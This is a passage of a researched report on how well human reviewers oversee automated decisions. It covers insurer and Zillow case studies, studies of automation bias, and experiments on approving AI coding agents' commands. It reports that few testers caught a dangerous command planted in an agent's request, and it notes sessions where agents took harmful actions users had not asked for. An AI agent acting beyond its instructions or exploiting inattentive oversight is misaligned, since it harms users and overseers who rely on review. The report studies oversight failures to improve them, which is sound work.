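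Cigna disputes most of this. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that speeds up payments to doctors, and said it is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. On its website, Cigna says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, was certain it had helped Cigna's own profits. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

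If the 94% figure is right, PxDx gets most clinics their money sooner. But Cigna could pay the matching claims just as quickly and still have somebody read the other 6%.

Patients sued in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because medical directors had signed the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button", went against what the plans clearly said. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds. The judge therefore interpreted the promise, for now, but did not decide how Cigna's doctors had worked. The judge also dismissed the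 patients' claims for the unpaid benefits and found that three of the six patients had never been through PxDx.

The patients' remaining complaint is narrower: that Cigna promised a doctor's judgement and did not provide it. They can win without proving that any denial was medically wrong. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), two named patients remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked for a schedule that gave them until March 2027 to argue over whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

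### UnitedHealth

The dispute at UnitedHealth is about how freely staff could depart from the predictions of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth bought the tool's owner, naviHealth, in May 2020. It used the tool in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount to cover people, most of them over 65, so each extra day in a nursing home costs the insurer money.

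As the company describes its oversight, people make the decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth, told Becker's that staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But the health news site STAT reported in 2023, based on internal documents, that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

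For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, staff had practically no room to disagree with the prediction. If they applied it more leniently, to an average over many patients, an employee who kept one patient five days longer than predicted would have had to cut a total of nearly five days from other patients' stays.

Even a very good prediction would not justify such a goal. Suppose nH Predict correctly estimates that patients of a certain age with a certain kind of hip fracture need 17 days on average. Some will be ready to leave in 12 days and others will need 25, perhaps because they live alone or catch an infection. The employee who meets the patient is there to notice such things, but a target of 17 days leaves that knowledge unused, even though a test of the model's average accuracy would find no error.

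In October 2024 the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, an investigation of the insurers UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer often has to approve care after a hospital stay in advance. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of such requests in 2019, according to an article filed as testimony with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. For skilled nursing homes alone, the refusal rate rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022. The company was automating its approval process during those years, partly through naviHealth.

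Refusals rose sharply, but we can't tell from these figures whether nH Predict caused the rise or whether the additional refusals were wrong. The pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same years, and CVS, like UnitedHealthcare, refused care after a hospital stay about three times as often as it refused requests in general. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare similar patients whose cases staff handled with and without the tool, or have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals.

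Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and they hope to represent many others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their central allegation, that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements. Claims that the AI has a "90% error rate" have spread widely online, and Potter responded to them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (September 2026). The figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which bases it on denials reversed on appeal. If 1,000 people are denied care, 10 appeal and 9 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but that doesn't show how many of the other 990 denials were wrong.

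UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. In March 2026 the court ordered it to produce documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company needed an extra month because some records went back nearly nine years, InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports. In August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The documents may show whether the 1% goal existed as STAT described it and what happened to staff who missed it, which matters more for oversight than the tool's accuracy.

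### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow is known for the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value. It also ran Zillow Offers, which used algorithms to make quick cash offers for homes, then repaired and resold them. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. Investors who later sued the company say this removed the pricing expert from that step.

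Kessler Topaz (2026), a law firm representing those investors, gives the fullest account of what went wrong, though only from their side. Zillow's leaders believed the business had to grow and cut costs to succeed. When Zillow missed its home-buying targets in 2021, they concluded that the pricing model was setting prices too low for current conditions. Under a plan called Project Ketchup, they added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices to buy more homes, and Zillow ended up paying far too much. The lawyers allege that Zillow was meanwhile telling investors it had improved the model.

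Zillow closed its home-buying business in November 2021 and laid off a quarter of its staff, as The Real Deal's *Zestimate* (2021) reported. In the third quarter alone, it wrote down the value of the homes it owned by about $304 million. Zillow attributed this to home prices being much harder to forecast than it had expected.

If the investors are right, the model produced prices that would have bought fewer homes, and managers overrode it because they wanted more. That is closer to the opposite of the common account, in which nobody supervised the algorithm. An override is good oversight only if the reason for it is good, so a company that simply counted overrides would have rated Project Ketchup very highly. Zillow says the problem was the forecasts. Both explanations could be true, since a manager who adds a few percent to every offer leaves less room for a forecast that is too high.

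Unlike the hypothetical insurer, Zillow bore most of the cost of its mistake. Homeowners who sold at inflated prices profited, while Zillow had to report its losses to shareholders within months, and it shut the business down. Bearing the cost made the company stop quickly, but it didn't prevent the mistake, because the losses appeared only when Zillow valued or resold the homes, and by then it owned thousands.

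A federal judge largely refused to dismiss the investors' suit in December 2022, according to Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. The suit concerns what Zillow told investors, so a verdict may never establish whether the pricing was careless. The court allowed the investors to sue as a group in August 2024, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The case was on hold for a time from November 2024, according to the law firm Hagens Berman (2024). In July 2026, the court set the trial for September 2027 (Law360).

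### Meta

Before Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed a product, teams of reviewers considered whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Until then, people had done almost all of them.

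Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks the AI identified and what the team must do before launch. TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*, which summarizes NPR's report, notes that the documents included sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Product teams wanted faster launches, and a review that takes seconds removes a queue. It may also apply standards more consistently than a tired human reviewer.

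A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny, meant "creating higher risks" (TechRepublic, *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*, 2025). Zvika Krieger, formerly Meta's director of responsible innovation, accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but warned against pushing it too far. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed important problems. The privacy campaign group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot judge risks that call for legal, ethical, privacy and security expertise at once.

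Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. It kept a separate process for products in the European Union and said that large language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

The 90% figure is less alarming if most changes are trivial, as they may well be at a company that alters its apps constantly. Keeping people for the hard cases is also sensible, but its success depends on how Meta identifies those cases. If the product team's own answers determine whether a change counts as low-risk, a team that overlooks a danger to teenagers will also leave it off the form, and no human reviewer will see it. This can happen even with an honest team, if it has a launch date to meet and nobody who has worked on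 child safety.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the department responsible for these reviews and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. The plan therefore went ahead at least in part, and it left fewer people to handle hard cases. The evidence so far describes how Meta changed its process, but not the results. To judge those, an outsider would need experienced reviewers to check a random sample of the changes that passed automatically and report how many they would have stopped.

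### Which part of the oversight failed

These cases are easy to lump together as "AI without human oversight", but the weakness is different in each.

| Company | Apparent weakness | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Reviewers had almost no time | Medical directors approved denials of claims that PxDx had flagged | The 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes, and how many denials were wrong |
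| UnitedHealth | Staff had little freedom to disagree | Refusals of care after hospital rose from 8.7% to 22.7% in three years | The 1% goal, and whether nH Predict caused the rise |
| Zillow | Managers wanted more purchases | Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars and closed the business | Whether the overlays caused the losses, and whether executives misled investors |
| Meta | Software replaced most reviewers | Meta confirmed that it was automating decisions it considers low-risk | How many risky changes pass as low-risk |

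Software error is the least documented part of these cases. Cigna's PxDx seems to have matched codes as its designers intended. Nobody outside UnitedHealth has published a test of nH Predict, and Zillow's forecasts are hard to judge separately from what managers did with them. A better model might have helped Zillow, but it would not have given Cigna's doctors a reason to open a file.

The three companies also needed different remedies. Cigna's doctors could approve claims, so more time could have changed some decisions if the scorecard had stopped rewarding speed. At UnitedHealth, if STAT's account is right, an extra hour with each patient would have achieved little while the 1% goal remained. Staff there needed permission to depart from the prediction without having to justify their averages afterwards. Zillow needed someone who could effectively challenge its executives and stop them overpaying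 for houses, though it already had enough people with authority.

More of this was deliberate than the research on gradual drift would suggest. The shuttle engineers came to tolerate damaged seals gradually, but quick denials were part of Cigna's design from the beginning. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. Meta announced its plan to staff and defended it in public. When a company has knowingly accepted a risk, training reviewers or reminding them to be careful will have no effect, because they are already doing what the company wants. The company has to change its decision, which usually takes pressure from a court, a regulator or an unhappy client. Several legislatures have since tried to restrict automated denials.

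### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases became public because journalists obtained internal documents from Cigna, UnitedHealth and Meta, and because Zillow, as a listed company, had to disclose its losses. A company that cut its reviews and saw no harm would have produced no leak, lawsuit or write-down from which to reconstruct what happened.

Case studies alone, however many there are, can't show how often cutting human review leads to serious damage, because we also need some idea of how often such damage becomes public. Suppose that 1,000 companies cut human review and that the systems at all but 20 work well enough to avoid serious damage. If half of those 20 cases come to light, the public hears of 10 scandals. The public would also hear of 10 if 500 of the companies did serious damage but only 2% of the cases came to light.

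Many failures go unreported, as successes do, so the known cases don't necessarily exaggerate the danger. A patient who pays a $350 bill instead of appealing is never recorded as a victim of a rushed review, and neither is a job applicant who gets no reply. The health insurance cases surfaced partly because patients receive a letter, can appeal, and sometimes have a lawyer or a doctor in the family. An employer could approve its recruitment software's decisions in bulk for years without being discovered.

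The four companies are also large, American and, apart from Zillow, among the biggest in their industries, so they attract more journalists and lawsuits than a regional lender does. Three of the four systems predate the recent growth of generative AI, and PxDx is more than a decade old. The cases are therefore good evidence that people can sign off on decisions without reviewing them, or that a target can take away a reviewer's discretion, but poor evidence of how common either is today. A single company can find out how often this happens in its own work without much difficulty. The invented insurer could take 500 of last month's refusals at random, including those nobody appealed, and pay experienced handlers to decide them again without seeing the original decision. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours and cost about $2,000.

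## Does a person who approves each decision catch the errors?

Reviewers catch some errors, but often far fewer than companies expect. The key measure is the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects. In a large experiment in 2026, paid testers caught fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. Reviewers in other settings have resisted bad recommendations, so a low catch rate isn't inevitable.

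### How reviewing turns into approving

Suppose the insurer hires a new handler to review refusals before they go out. At five minutes a file, she gets through about 90 a day. If 1% of the refusals are wrong, she sees about one error a day on average, and none on two days in five. After a few weeks she has learned, correctly, that reading the file hardly ever changes the outcome.

Even people who try hard struggle to stay alert for rare errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), cited experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A handler who opens a new file every five minutes has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, still list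 long periods of passive monitoring among the tasks that suit people poorly.

The handler also sees the system's answer before she sees the evidence. The screen shows "slow leak", so she opens the plumber's report looking for signs of a slow leak, and a remark about old damp in the next room seems to confirm one. If she had read the report first, she might have noticed the sentence about the burst joint. This is automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the handler does when she approves this refusal. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a handler pays a fraudulent claim that the system let through. According to earlier research reviewed in the paper, complex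 tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on automation, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them more careful.

Overriding the system usually takes more work than approving its decision. The handler can approve with one click, but to override she has to choose a reason, write a note and perhaps persuade a supervisor. If that takes ten extra minutes, she closes two fewer files for each override, which counts against her when she has a target for files closed. She also takes more of the blame for overriding a correct refusal, which is her mistake alone, than for approving a wrong one, which looks like the system's mistake.

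The approver's skill may also fade, which was Bainbridge's deeper worry. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then count on people to step in when the automation fails. But the automation takes away the everyday practice that keeps them able to do so. A handler who settled claims for ten years knows what damage from a burst pipe usually looks like, but one who joined after the system arrived may never have settled a claim from scratch. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

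A medical study suggests that doctors can lose skill within months of starting to use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that Polish doctors carried out without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The two groups of patients may have differed, so the tool may not explain the whole drop.

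### Reviewers who can't tell, and reviewers who don't object

A reviewer who catches few of the AI's errors may be unable to recognise them, or may recognise them but seldom object. Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell these two problems apart, and Gaube and colleagues apply it to monitoring AI.

When the handler reads a file, she becomes more or less suspicious of the system's decision. Her suspicion varies from file to file, but on average it is higher when the decision is wrong. Call the gap between the two averages *d*′ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. It describes how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and when it is zero she is guessing. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, *c*, measured from her average suspicion of a right decision. If suspicion follows a bell curve in both cases, then

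catch rate = 1 − Φ(*c* − *d*′)  and  needless objection rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The needless objection rate is the share of right decisions to which she objects. Applied to all 10,000 of the insurer's daily decisions, the formulas give these results:

| Reviewer | *d*′ | *c* | Errors caught, of 100 | Needless objections, of 9,900 |
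|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31 | 1,571 |
| Good judge who seldom objects | 2.0 | 2.5 | 31 | 61 |
| Poor judge who objects more | 0.5 | 0.0 | 69 | 4,950 |
| Good judge who objects more | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69 | 661 |

The poor judge and the cautious good judge have the same catch rate, so a manager who looked only at catch rates would treat them alike. Encouraging the good judge to speak up more than doubles the number of errors caught, but adds some work. The same encouragement makes the poor judge object to half of the correct decisions, so that person needs training, better information or a different job.

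The theory also explains why good judges seldom object. A handler who simply wants to be right as often as possible should set her threshold at

*c* = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*′

where *p* is the system's error rate. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, a good judge (*d*′ = 2) who follows this rule catches 46% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, she catches about 10%. She has become neither lazier nor less able. Errors are now so rare that most of her suspicions are false alarms, and she is right to ignore all but the strongest. Customers are still better off with the more accurate system, since about 90 errors a day get through instead of about 540, but the review contributes much less.

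Managers can help the handler catch more errors without training her. If she treated a missed error as 20 times as bad as a needless objection, her best threshold for objecting would fall and she would catch 58 of the 100 errors. An insurer that criticises handlers for every unnecessary override encourages them to object less often and so miss more errors.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

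In the best-known experiment on whether good AI makes people careless, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters judged 12 practice applications before the 32 that counted.

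| Tool's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a statistically significant difference. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which people check a recommendation only if they doubt it enough to justify the effort. Suppose that checking always gives the right answer but is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 10%. A recruiter would then check a tool that is right 85% of the time and make no mistakes, but would trust one that is right 95% of the time and be wrong in the other 5% of cases. By this reasoning, people would almost never check a system as accurate as the insurer's,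 which is wrong 1% of the time.

The evidence that people made worse decisions with the better tool is much weaker. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. The group with the weaker tool had a clearer lead on a second measure that gave more weight to confident answers, but that result was of borderline statistical significance. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a stronger claim from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI.

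The recruiters objected often enough, so the title's image of a sleeping driver doesn't quite fit either, but they couldn't tell when they should object. Those with the 85% tool overruled it in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%, so at least 11 of every 26 overrides were mistakes. They would have scored about 11 percentage points higher by copying every recommendation. Those with the nearly perfect tool overruled it 15% of the time and were almost always wrong to do so.

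A wider set of experiments suggests the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

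| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was already better than they were, adding them made the results worse. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence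 made no significant difference on average, so companies may not improve review by adding an explanation to the screen.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers with little at stake. All the experiments predate today's models. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more reviewers will be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers prevent rare, serious errors. A handler who wrongly changed ten trivial decisions but prevented one disastrous refusal would lower the insurer's accuracy and might still be worth having.

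Managers in real companies have also overruled good advice. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examines 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose a yellow applicant over a green one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had been using information that the test didn't capture, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Staying in a job is only one sign of a good hire, but these firms cared about it because replacing staff is expensive.

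### Approval as permission, and as blame

Requiring human review can make things worse if reviewers often fail. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively "an uninterrogated assumption" and warns that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms".

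Suppose a regulator is about to stop an insurer from automating refusals because 5% of them would be wrong, but allows it after the insurer promises that a handler will approve each one. If the handlers catch a tenth of the errors, 4.5% of refusals are still wrong, and customers are worse off than if the insurer had never offered the review. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works before the public could examine and approve the plan.

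The argument depends on what would have happened without the promise of review. If the insurer would have launched the system anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten does some good. Companies can launch many systems without asking a regulator, so the promise may instead reassure the directors or a large customer. Those people can make the same mistake as Green's legislators and accept a reviewer's presence as proof that the review works.

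The reviewer may also take the blame, as the operator of the Uber test car did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blaming the nearest person protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. The pilots took much of the blame, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand.

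The insurer's refusal letter for the ruined kitchen floor carries the handler's name. She didn't choose the model, the five-minute limit or the target for closed files, and she can't change any of them. Gaube and colleagues describe such arrangements as giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Blaming her is unfair and hides the cause. If the insurer treats the refusal as a handler's mistake and sends her for retraining, the system will keep misreading plumbers' reports. To hold the right people accountable, the insurer needs a record of who set the time limit and the target as well as who clicked "approve".

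### Time, information and authority

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these reviewers never had a fair chance to catch the errors. Their best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that summarises hundreds of items from public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

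The county later found a fault that had fed wrong data into some scores, often zeros where there should have been entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The cases were real, and staff did not know about the fault.

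These staff had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard the caller and could look up the records themselves. Their managers also expected them to treat the score as one consideration among several. The handler who sees only a recommendation and a plumber's report is in a weaker position to catch errors. Although the staff in the study followed wrong scores less often, they may still have missed most of them, and most wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The study also concerned predictions about people's futures, where research has more often found that users distrust algorithms. Automation bias appears more in diagnostic work, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether a pipe burst.

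Gaube and colleagues turn the defenders' reply into a list of conditions. Reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and enough time to do so. In a hiring example, the researchers found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The framework helps find such gaps, but the researchers have not tested whether organisations that meet the conditions catch more errors.

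In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many of them checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. This raises the question of which decisions a person should review at all.

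Time was less of a problem in the other study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which followed eight university tutors for three months. Every week, each tutor had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked. They still described the task as boring, tedious and "like a chore", and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings.

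The tutors mainly complained that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. For the first two months the comments had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The researchers then used the comments to update the assistant once, and redesigned the screen. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study suggests that reviewers with enough time and freedom can still lose interest, but eight tutors are too few to support a general rule, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

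Time, information and authority are therefore not quite enough. The workshop study with the exam answers cites four conditions for effective oversight, including the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person has to want to do the job properly. The insurer could help by telling handlers what happened to the decisions they approved. The complaints team already knows which refusals it reversed, and a handler who learns that three refusals she approved last month were wrong has a better reason to read the next file.

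### Agents that ask permission for every step

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. A person can approve each action, or let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Software developers have the most experience with this choice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

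Coding agents have commonly asked the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

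Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline often called approval fatigue. An automated check, which uses a separate model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both the automated check and a person's approval would have stopped 943, barely more than the automated check alone.

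These testers had the information on their screens and the authority to refuse, but they were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also makes the product and was explaining why it would stop asking for permission by default. Signal detection requires a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate, and the announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands the automated check would have blocked. A check that blocks too much will tempt users to switch it off.

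Data from real use partly support the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Users reject 39% of the plans that an agent presents for a whole task, but approve 97% of its individual commands. A plan shows them an approach they may dislike, whereas a single command makes little sense without the rest of the job. The difference suggests that the people who approve nearly every command are able to object. Some users also want fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. The most common worry among the 21, shared by 13, was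 subtle bugs that get through review.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to shift from approving its actions to interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are watching actively.

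More interruptions may not mean that people are paying closer attention. People who approve every command can object by refusing one. Once they turn approvals off, they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they paid no more attention than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In a large sample, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

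Interviews suggest that active watching is even rarer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Stepping in midway didn't always help, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

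These developers put most of their effort in before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, they restricted what it could delete, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Others used shortcuts:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
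|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof | The tests miss the fault |
| Skimming the changes and the agent's summary | The error is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. The first three can be reasonable if someone checks that the plan matches the work and that the tests are good. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is harder to defend, because it removes scrutiny where the person is least able to notice errors. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

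Watching and interrupting therefore seems better than approving every command, mainly because constant approval works badly. But neither study measured how many errors people catch by watching. An insurer's agent might read a plumber's report, assess the damage and write to the customer. The insurer could ask a claims handler to approve the agent's conclusion, with the evidence attached, rather than each file it opens. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

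Watching will also get harder if agents work for longer. The developers in the interviews mostly delegated small tasks, and half of all turns in Anthropic's coding agent last less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Watching one of those from start to finish would exceed the half-hour limit Bainbridge described.

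## How much review is worth its cost, and of which decisions?

Reviewing all 10,000 of the insurer's daily decisions would take about 833 hours and cost $40,000. A handler can review about 90 files a day, so the work would occupy 111 people full-time. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how often the system is wrong, what an error costs, and whose costs the insurer counts. The answer also changes if the insurer can choose which decisions to review.

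### Why 111 handlers would not be enough

Files do not arrive at a steady pace. Handlers who have just enough time for an average hour fall behind in a busy one, and they can't use a quiet hour to review files that haven't arrived yet. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single reviewer when files arrive at random and reviews vary in length:

average time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

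The service time is the average length of a review. Utilisation is the share of the day the reviewer spends reviewing. The time in the system includes the wait and the review.

| Utilisation | Average time in the system for a five-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes |

A manager who raises utilisation from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work from the same staff, but customers wait four times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

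Files wait much less when reviewers share a queue. With ten handlers, a file waits only when all ten are busy, and the average time falls to about 6 minutes at 80% utilisation and 13 minutes at 95%. But people don't always behave as the formula assumes. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* compared pooled and separate queues in a hospital emergency department. When each doctor had a separate queue, patients' stays were 17% shorter and their waits 9% shorter than under pooling. Interviews suggested that doctors felt more responsible for patients who were clearly theirs and moved them along more actively. Claims handlers might likewise leave an awkward file in a shared queue for someone else.

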